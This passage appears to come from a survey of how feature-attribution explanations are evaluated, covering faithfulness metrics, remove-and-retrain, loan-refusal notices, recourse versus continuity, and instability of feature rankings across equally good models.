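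Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rate the same selection in opposite ways. Suppose a model outputs max(a, b), both inputs are 1, deleting an input sets it to zero, and the explanation selects only a. Keeping only a gives max(1, 0) = 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. Deleting a gives max(0, 1) = 1, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score. If the model outputs min(a, b) instead, the same selection scores 1 on both measures, which is the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct. For max(a, b), a alone is enough to produce the output, but the output does not depend on a while b is present.

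Selecting both features gives the best score on both metrics for either model. Selecting everything always gives perfect sufficiency, so a fair comparison has to fix how much each explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results. They tested three ways of scoring words in film reviews, including attention, the weights a network uses to combine words.

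| Method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed most closely with people, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. The ranking of methods varied across the data sets, and DeYoung and colleagues call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

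### Deletion makes unnatural inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a score may fall after deletion only because the altered input looks nothing like the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there and the original network could not use it.

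The same weakness makes the scores easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the model a component that detects whether words have been removed from a text, so that the model can behave differently when they have. On one data set, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's accuracy on the task.

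Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first, but with retraining it stayed level until the informative features began to be removed.

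Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better on photographs than a random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than the method whose outputs it averages, although it had been the steadiest in earlier tests of continuity. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one using the squares of the noisy gradients and the other their variance, did much better than random.

However, retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. A faithful explanation of the model that uses height in centimetres and ignores height in inches identifies centimetres as the input that matters. But a network retrained without centimetres learns to use inches instead, so its accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest deleting different amounts of the input, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is gone. That would reveal the redundancy,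 but not which copy the original model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a ranking can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In their counterexample, the inputs are two coin tosses and the label is the result of the first. If a bad model relies on the second toss, a faithful explanation ranks that toss highest, but deleting it leaves the label perfectly predictable, so the explanation scores poorly. An explanation that ranks the first toss highest whatever the model does gets the best possible score.

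Real images show a similar bias. When half of each bird photograph was removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed one random rectangle. Neither pattern depends on the model, but the rectangle removes whole parts of the bird. Blurring a heatmap also makes its top-ranked pixels clump together. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score for ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81. Song, Cha and Seo conclude that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of a more informative explanation.

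### Three metrics, three winners

Better handling of deleted features would not make the metrics agree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

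The proof uses one model with four features that are each present or absent. The model's score is 20 when all four are present, and adding a feature never lowers it. Deleting one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these single deletions, while the other two metrics use each explanation's top two features.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
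|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Different features rank best on each metric. Features 1 and 2 cause the largest drops when deleted one at a time, but the two together score only 1 out of 20 without the other features, so their sufficiency is poor. Features 3 and 4 have excellent comprehensiveness because deleting them leaves only features 1 and 2.

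Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, s is the model's score, ν is the distribution of comparisons ω, ℓ assesses each comparison, and A combines the assessments. They rebuilt eight existing metrics in this form, each with exactly the same rankings as the original.

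| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes from a chosen distribution | Attributions predict the change in score | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features moved to the baseline | Summed attributions track the drop | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Score falls | One comparison |
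| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top-ranked features altered | Score falls | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Score moves either way | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Score is high | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to all other features | Score hardly moves | Mean |

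Shanklin and colleagues argue that there are so many metrics because faithfulness is a shared but "incompletely specified" requirement, not because researchers have rival ideas of it or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and a list of features does not contain one. "Feature a" can mean that a is enough for the output or that the output depends on a. For max(a, b) at (1, 1), only the first is true. Likewise, a list of scores can be a prediction of how the output will change or only a ranking. On this view, developers should decide what the explanation is for, and therefore what it claims, before they choose a metric.

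The argument is convincing for the eight metrics in the table, but they share a standard of accuracy partly because of how the framework selects them. It admits only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, which excludes ROAR. All eight would give the same result for two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning process, and anyone who takes that process to be the model's internal steps would say that none of the eight measures faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such disagreements about the concept itself and limit their conclusion to feature attributions and selected features.

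### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to US loan refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and that the notice may not leave out a principal reason. They read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. (In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, but the statute and the commentary still stand.)

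Requiring lenders to give reasons in these notices is meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct mistakes in their records. But the commentary does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method on which the bank later applied for a patent. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the method ranks notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would. This metric moves random groups of factors to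 their reference values and correlates the fall in the risk score with the fraction of the notice's factors that each group contains. Shanklin and colleagues then asked which of the metric's design choices the legal setting supports.

It gives good grounds for choosing the reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than accepting her, so it should compare her with someone who qualified. A reference close to the pass mark also shows her most directly where she fell short. Suppose a risk score adds 10 points for each missed payment and 1 for each $1,000 of debt, and the lender accepts scores up to 50. An applicant with 4 missed payments and $50,000 of debt scores 90. If the reference is a borderline applicant with 3 missed payments and $20,000 of debt, debt accounts for 30 points of the difference and missed payments for 10. If the reference is an excellent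 applicant with the same debt but no missed payments, debt still accounts for 30 points, but missed payments now account for 40.

Nair and colleagues' method allows a borderline reference, but their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. The law does not clearly forbid this. One of the commentary's two sample methods compares the applicant with people at or just above the pass mark, but the other uses the average of all applicants. The setting therefore supports a borderline reference but does not strictly require one.

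How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice listing the two largest factors names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of her credit use is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

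Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice, as in the max(a, b) problem. A lender who uses Shapley values therefore has to argue that dividing a joint effect fairly matters more here than showing applicants the most useful correction, and the commentary does not settle that. Shanklin and colleagues leave the metric's other choices, how it assesses and combines the comparisons, for future work.

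### Language models' stated reasons

Because a language model can explain its own answer in fluent prose, its explanations can easily be plausible but are hard to check for faithfulness. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

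Deletion tests are hard to interpret here. A model may still call a review positive after a tester removes every word that expresses an opinion. This may mean that the stated reasons were false, or that the model relied on general knowledge when the text no longer made sense. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma can change an answer, and that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

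Other tests alter the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) lists four ways to do this: cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, paraphrase the reasoning, or replace it with dots. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, it probably did not depend on the written steps. These metrics conflict too. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that metrics for explanations in words can disagree substantially, enough to change which explanations a researcher would select as the most faithful.

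The most encouraging evidence comes from prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for answers and explanations on questions about health, business and ethics. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

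(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger.

But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and it cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

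This test avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection because nobody rates the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanation, and subtracting the simulator's accuracy without the explanation partly corrects for this. Mayne and colleagues also avoid unnatural inputs by taking the similar questions from real data, with at most two features changed. But when two features are correlated in real data, a false explanation can go undetected. The income rule would get a perfect score on the lender's applicants, because all those with low incomes belong to the group. To expose it, a tester would have to invent a group member who earns £50,000, who would be unlike anyone in the data.

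## How the properties overlap and where they conflict

The income rule was consistent, continuous and contrastive but misdescribed the model, so those three properties don't guarantee faithfulness. Some properties follow from others, which can save a tester some work. Some pairs of properties conflict, and for certain models no method can have both.

### Which properties follow from others

Suppose a method meets this bound for some constant L, whichever runs produced the two explanations:

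‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

This is a Lipschitz bound, a strong form of continuity. When x and x′ are the same input, the right-hand side is zero, so two runs on that input must give the same explanation. Any method that meets the bound is therefore deterministic, and LIME with random sampling can't meet it for any L.

The argument holds only if the bound covers distance zero, where the inputs are identical, and some metrics leave that case out. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) measures instability as the average difference between the explanation of x and those of copies of x with random noise added. It scores repeated runs on x separately.

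Bounding how much explanations change with the input does not guarantee implementation invariance, because the bound only compares explanations of a single model. For example, a method could give every feature the same score, equal to the number of neurons in the network. Its explanations never change with the input, so it satisfies the bound with L = 0. But two networks that compute the same function with different numbers of neurons get different explanations.

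A method is implementation invariant if the difference between its attributions for two models is bounded by a distance between the models' functions. If the functions are equal everywhere, that distance is zero, so the attributions must be equal too. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves such a bound for methods that, like SHAP, measure what happens when features are missing. It also bounds how much the attributions can change when the input changes, with a constant that depends partly on how fast the model's output can change.

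Sarpong and Commey list several implications among the axioms for feature attributions. For example, standard layer-wise relevance propagation starts from f(x) and keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the scores of the input features must add up to f(x). They also say that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, summation to the output implies that the feature gets a non-zero score. This follows only with the further premise that unchanged features get zero. For f = x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the attribution (0, 1) has the right sum but assigns the whole score to the feature that did not change. Integrated gradients avoid this mistake because they multiply by the change in each feature.

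Summation to the output does not imply implementation invariance either. DeepLIFT gave (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) for two networks that compute the same function, and both attributions sum to 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reports that requiring summation without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model always returns 5, no feature has any effect, so each should get a score of zero, but the scores would have to add up to 5.

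Faithfulness implies consistency only if it is defined so that each function and input has exactly one correct explanation. A faithful method must then return that explanation on every run and for every implementation. For example, the explanation could be defined as the rate at which the output changes with each feature, which is the exact gradient. Even under this definition, faithfulness does not imply continuity, because the gradient of max(a, b) jumps where a = b. It does not guarantee contrastivity either, since a model may use the same evidence in the same proportions for two classes.

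### Four simple explainers

Of the explainers in the table, only the gradient uses the model. The other three are useless as explanations of it. The constant explainer always returns the same list of scores, and the random explainer draws new scores on every run. The edge detector is an image filter whose output resembles some heatmaps.

| Explainer | Consistency | Continuity | Contrastivity | Faithfulness |
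|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Random | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Edge detector | Pass | Pass, if its filter is smooth | Fail between classes, pass between images | Fail |
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail for ReLU networks | Pass, if the classes use different evidence | Pass for tiny changes only |

The constant explainer satisfies consistency and continuity because its output never changes. Sengupta and colleagues prove that a random vector, drawn once and then fixed, meets three of their four reliability axioms, which cover small changes to the input, the model and the data. It fails only the axiom about duplicate features. Satisfying these properties therefore shows that an explanation is stable, but a tester still has to check whether it is stable for a good reason.

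The random explainer fails continuity because it fails consistency. It passes the usual test of contrastivity because any two of its explanations differ. Its main use is to check the metrics themselves. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) draws both explanations and predictions at random, on the principle that any correct stability measure must then indicate a lack of robustness.

Random scores also provide a baseline for faithfulness metrics. Spieker and colleagues shifted each feature by the same amount and compared the size of the change in the output with the size of the attribution. The rank correlation was about zero for random attributions. For SHAP it was 0.63 on house prices and 0.29 on wine quality, and for LIME it was 0.71 and 0.31. Both methods' attributions clearly contain information about the models, though not much for wine. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of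 Local Explanations* (2022) includes an explainer that always highlights the first word of a film review. Its scores were also rather low, as they should be for an explainer that ignores the model.

The edge detector's output differs between two photographs, so it passes a contrastivity test that compares inputs. But it fails a test that compares the explanations for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, because its output is the same for both.

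The gradient is the most informative of the four, but it fails continuity because the slope of a ReLU network itself jumps. It is also faithful only for tiny changes in the input, as the flat-topped network showed.

The constant explainer and the gradient each have two passes in the first three columns, so counting passes would not separate them. Combining the useless explainers makes the problem worse, because the method that gives each class its own fixed random heatmap passes for consistency and continuity and does well on most tests of contrastivity.

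### Why continuity and recourse conflict

Recourse is a change that people can make to their own features to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can both be continuous and always point towards recourse.

They treat an attribution as a direction. A positive score tells the reader to increase a feature, and a negative score to decrease it. Suppose a person at x can move a distance of at most δ and wants a gain of at least τ. Let T(x) be the set of points within reach that achieve the gain. A method e is recourse sensitive if, wherever T(x) is not empty,

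e(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This requirement is easy to meet on its own because the scores can have any scale, any successful option will do, and the method may return anything for people who have no options. For example, a method can meet it by returning the change that leads to the nearest successful counterfactual.

Now take the model f(x) = x², and suppose the output must rise by at least 1 while x can move by at most 2. Moving right by 2 raises the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, which is at least 1 if x ≥ −0.75. Moving left by 2 raises it by 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 if x ≤ 0.75. If the full move in one direction fails, any shorter move in that direction also fails.

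| Position | Moves that work | Attribution must be |
|---|---|---|
| x < −0.75 | Left | Negative |
| −0.75 ≤ x ≤ 0.75 | Left or right | Negative or positive, but not zero |
| x > 0.75 | Right | Positive |

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must equal zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between has recourse, and an attribution of zero doesn't show them which way to move. So no attribution for this model is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The output of x² never jumps, so this obstacle is different from the one Sengupta and colleagues found for models whose outputs do.

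Each method must either be discontinuous or fail to give recourse at some point. SmoothGrad gives 2x for this model, which is continuous and points the right way everywhere except at x = 0, where it is zero. The nearest counterfactual always gives recourse but is discontinuous. At x = −0.01 it is 0.99 to the left, and at x = 0.01 it is 0.99 to the right, so two almost identical people get opposite advice.

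Fokkema and colleagues point out that even a jump at a single point affects everyone near it, because all of them can find a similar person with a very different explanation. SmoothGrad's values near zero have the correct sign but are tiny, so a reader who looks at the size of a bar in a chart may conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

The same x² shape can arise in an ordinary application. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model squares the difference between the two average brightnesses. For one rejected picture, gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave all pixels the same barely visible negative value, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive value. The user needed to increase the contrast, for example by darkening the background. None of these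 explanations helped, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount does not change the contrast.

Integrated gradients can fail over a much wider range. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the attribution is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at x = 3 with a reach of 2 who wants a lower output has to move right, but the attribution points left. This is a flaw in integrated gradients only if people read the attribution as advice, since its sign correctly shows that the output is lower at 3 than at the baseline.

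### When the conflict arises and how to avoid it

The general theorem covers people who can change everything, people who can change only a few features, and people who can move only in certain directions. It has three main conditions:

- The person's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- There is a starting output that doesn't satisfy the person and another output that would.
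- The person can move along some straight line of possible inputs that is longer than their reach.

At least one continuous model then has no attribution that is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The theorem does not show that every model has this problem, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models, because it arises whenever a region where only "left" works and a region where only "right" works are joined by one where both work.

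Requiring a larger gain can remove the conflict by leaving some people without recourse. If the required gain in the x² example is 9 instead of 1, moving right works only when x ≥ 1.25 and moving left only when x ≤ −1.25. Nobody between these points has recourse, so the attribution can pass through zero there and 2x meets both requirements.

Many people may have no way to reverse a decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports that on one data set of 5,842 people, between 22% and 53% of those refused had no available change that would reverse the decision, and only 25% to 41% could reverse it by changing a single feature. It also found that standard attribution scores can highlight features that are uninformative or misleading for recourse. Recourse sensitivity permits any attribution for people without options, so it does not rule out such scores for them. An explanation meant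 as advice should make clear when no available change would reverse the decision.

The conflict also vanishes if the person wants a "yes" and the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Every applicant then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's features change. For the lender who requires 2a + b ≥ 6, an applicant at (1, 3) should move by (0.4, 0.2), and a similar applicant at (1.1, 3) by (0.32, 0.16).

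Suppose a model with two features accepts only points on or outside a circle. Advice on how to be accepted should send people just left of the centre to the left and people just right of it to the right, and no choice at the centre makes that advice continuous. If the model accepted the points inside the circle instead, the accepted set would be convex and the problem would disappear. Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable to restrict models to such sets, because adding one squared feature can bring the conflict back.

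They suggest changing the explanation instead, so that it returns a set of directions. For x², people left of −0.75 would get "left", people right of 0.75 would get "right", and everyone in between would get both. No single attribution would then have to pass through zero, and researchers could measure continuity using definitions made for sets.

That remedy has drawbacks. A new option still appears suddenly at −0.75, and whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the definition. With the Hausdorff distance, one of the measures they mention, going from "left" to "left or right" is a large jump. The explanation also gets longer, and at the centre of the circle it contains infinitely many directions. Someone has to choose among them, and a program that shows only one brings the original problem back.

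Another suggestion is to explain the model through a more abstract feature. For example, the advice "Increase the contrast between yourself and the background" is correct for every rejected picture and never changes direction. This approach works only if the reader can turn the advice into an action, which is easy for a photograph but may be hard for a credit record.

### Ranking features that can swap places

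A different conflict appears when researchers compare models instead of inputs. The models that fit the same data about equally well form a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term to machine learning, taking it from Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. All the models in Spieker and colleagues' set for house prices used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

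Equally good models can rank features differently even when the features are independent. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model, all with low error. In the formula itself, credit utilisation had a SHAP importance of 25 and delinquencies had 24, but two of the five models ranked delinquencies higher.

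Correlation between features allows much larger swaps of weight. Suppose the outcome depends equally on two features, each with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Moving an amount t of weight from one feature to the other raises a linear model's expected squared error by 2t²(1 − ρ). If the Rashomon set allows up to 0.02 of extra error, t can be at most 0.10 when ρ = 0 but 0.45 when ρ = 0.95. When ρ = 1, as for height in centimetres and height in inches, t has no limit.

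Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that such swaps rule out an ideal ranking. Let φⱼ(f) be the overall importance of feature j in model f, such as its average absolute SHAP value. The theorem has one premise about the models, which is that some pair of features j and k can swap places. There are two models f and f′ with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). It then considers three requirements for a ranking:

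- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature more importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is free of ties if it places one feature of every pair above the other.

Suppose a ranking meets all three. Because it has no ties, it places either j above k or k above j. If it places j above k, stability requires the same order for f′. But f′ gives k more importance, so faithfulness requires k above j, which is a contradiction. If it places k above j, the same contradiction arises with f.

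If height is recorded in both centimetres and inches, model f could use only the centimetres column and model f′ only the inches column. Any fixed ranking of the two columns by importance would then be wrong for one of the models.

The proof is short, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. They compare it with Arrow's theorem on voting and call the part the two have in common "a one-line observation, not a theorem". The result depends heavily on their definition of stability, because a ranking that must be the same for every model can't match them all when they disagree. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a better algorithm won't remove the conflict.

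In the theorem, faithfulness means only that the ranking respects the order of the given importance scores. If those scores misdescribe the model, a faithful ranking can still be wrong about what the model does.

### When features really swap

The premise about swapping holds if the two features play the same role in the data and the type of model doesn't inherently favor either one. Exchanging the two inputs of any model that gives j more importance then produces a model that has the same expected error but gives k more importance. This doesn't require the features to be correlated, as Li's example also suggests.

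Real features seldom play exactly the same role, so how often their importance rankings swap has to be measured. In a breast cancer data set, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cells had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons across retrained models. Average area and average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped in only 2% of comparisons because one was clearly more important. Data from the lending company Lending Club contained three correlated pairs but no unstable rankings.

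Some of the instability in the breast cancer experiment arose because each model used a different split into training and test data. With one fixed test set and the same training data, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

A developer can eliminate the swaps by removing randomness from training. With every random step switched off, 50 runs of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, gave identical rankings. But training on different 80% samples of the data produced 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the randomness came from the program's own sampling. As with a fixed seed in LIME, removing the randomness can hide how easily the ranking could have been different.

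### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains M models with different seeds, calculates the SHAP importances for each, and averages them. The deployed model and its predictions stay the same. If the importances of two features are (10, 0) in one model of height and (0, 10) in another, the average is (5, 5), so the features tie.

With real data the averages are never exactly equal, so they test whether the difference is large compared with its variation between models:

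Z = |average difference| / (s / √M)

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two importances. A Z below 1.96 is reported as a tie. This can be misleading with few models, because a small Z may mean only that M is too small to detect a real difference.

Keeping the chance of reversing the true order to about 5% takes about M = 2.71 σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the difference across models. If Δ is a third of σ, 25 models are enough. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, Δ is about 0.15σ, so it takes about 120.

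With 25 models, the flip rate fell below 1% on one artificial dataset and to 3–4% on another. On Taiwanese credit-card data it averaged 4%. For perimeter and area, it was still 29.8%. The reported rate of zero for that pair with 50 models probably means little, since only 50 models existed and there was no second group to compare.

Taking more SHAP samples from a single model is not a substitute for averaging over several models. In the artificial data with a correlation of 0.5, the flip rate was 16.0% for single models, 16.2% after resampling within a model and 3.8% after averaging over 25 models. A method that ranked only pairs with clearly separated confidence intervals had a flip rate of 0.2%, but it left about 18 of the 40 pairs unranked.

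Settling for a ranking that is usually faithful does not help much either. If two features play exactly the same role, half of the models rely more on one and half on the other, so any fixed ranking of the two is wrong for half of the models.

### What Lean verified and what the survey measured

A computer has checked the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. The core result assumes only that two features swap. The Lean work also revealed two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions behind the paper's other results.

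The other results need more than a proof in Lean. One of them says that, in gradient boosting, the ratio of the most used feature's importance to that of another feature in its correlated group is 1/(1 − ρ²). This assumes, among other things, that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. Lean can confirm that the formula follows from these assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them. The table compares the predicted ratio with the ratio of split counts in trained models.

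| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula fits well at a correlation of 0.5 for the simplest trees but overstates the ratio severalfold at 0.95. Caraker and colleagues add a correction factor and describe their quantitative results as order-of-magnitude predictions. Their claim that ranking correlated features is "a coin flip" also goes beyond the core theorem, because the claim holds only when the two features have equal importance on average.

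They surveyed 77 public data sets to see how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. They called a pair unstable if more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. Correlated pairs appeared in 71 data sets, and 52 of the 77 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

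Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models would reveal a pair with a true rate of 10% only about a third of the time. But one unstable pair is enough to count a whole data set, so chance can also push the figure up. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable. If the pairs were independent, a data set with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of being counted. This may partly explain why the share is so high for data sets with many features. The survey also counts swaps between features too unimportant for anyone to report.

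The survey is good evidence that swaps are widespread in benchmark data, but weaker evidence of how often they change the top-ranked features, which are the ones people act on. A simulation of loan decisions tested this more directly, using five correlated kinds of income and 25 equally trained models. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have got a different main reason from at least one of the models.

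### Which requirement to give up

Fokkema and colleagues would sacrifice continuity when an explanation is meant for someone seeking recourse, and that seems right. An applicant gains nothing from sharing an explanation with a similar applicant if the change it suggests won't get her the decision she wants. A researcher describing how a model behaves across many cases may prefer a continuous attribution, provided nobody presents it as advice.

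The choice among faithfulness, stability and freedom from ties depends on whether the question is about one model or about the data. An engineer debugging a deployed model needs to know what that model does, so she should give up stability across retraining. The same goes for an auditor. Caraker and colleagues warn that two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about discrimination if they examined models trained with different seeds, but both may be right about the model they examined if one relies on postcode and the other on income. Averaging across the models would hide that difference.

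The same objection applies to their suggestion that loan refusals list income and the debt-to-income ratio as tied reasons. If the deployed model used only the ratio, a notice based on the average of 25 models would list income even though it played no part in the decision. This would be contrary to the official commentary on US credit law.

A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements predict a disease cares little about the random effects of one training run. For her, a ranking that flips half the time is worse than a tie. Ties also do little harm if she only has to decide which of two measurements to collect, since she can choose the cheaper one.

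A loan applicant who needs several months to improve her record wants advice that is faithful to the model that rejected her, but the lender may have replaced that model by the time she applies again. If the old model relied on one of two correlated features and the new one relies on the other, changing only the first may not help her. She would do better with a change that would get her approved under most of the equally good models, even if a smaller change would be enough under the current one.

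## Choosing a method by its scores

A developer who knows which properties she needs still has to pick a method, and the explanation often depends on that choice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Scoring the methods to find the best one runs into the same problem, because the metrics also conflict.

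### When methods disagree

Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought that raw attributions from different methods were not comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

Suppose two methods explain why a lender refused a loan. The first gives debt +5, income −4, missed payments +3 and age +1. The second gives debt +6, missed payments +4, income +2 and age +1. The first four measures in the table use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

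| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features on both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features in the same position on both lists | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Top features on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
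| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that estimates from samples) and four gradient methods. One data set, COMPAS, describes 4,937 US criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger for credit data with 20 features, and stronger still for news texts, where most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank.

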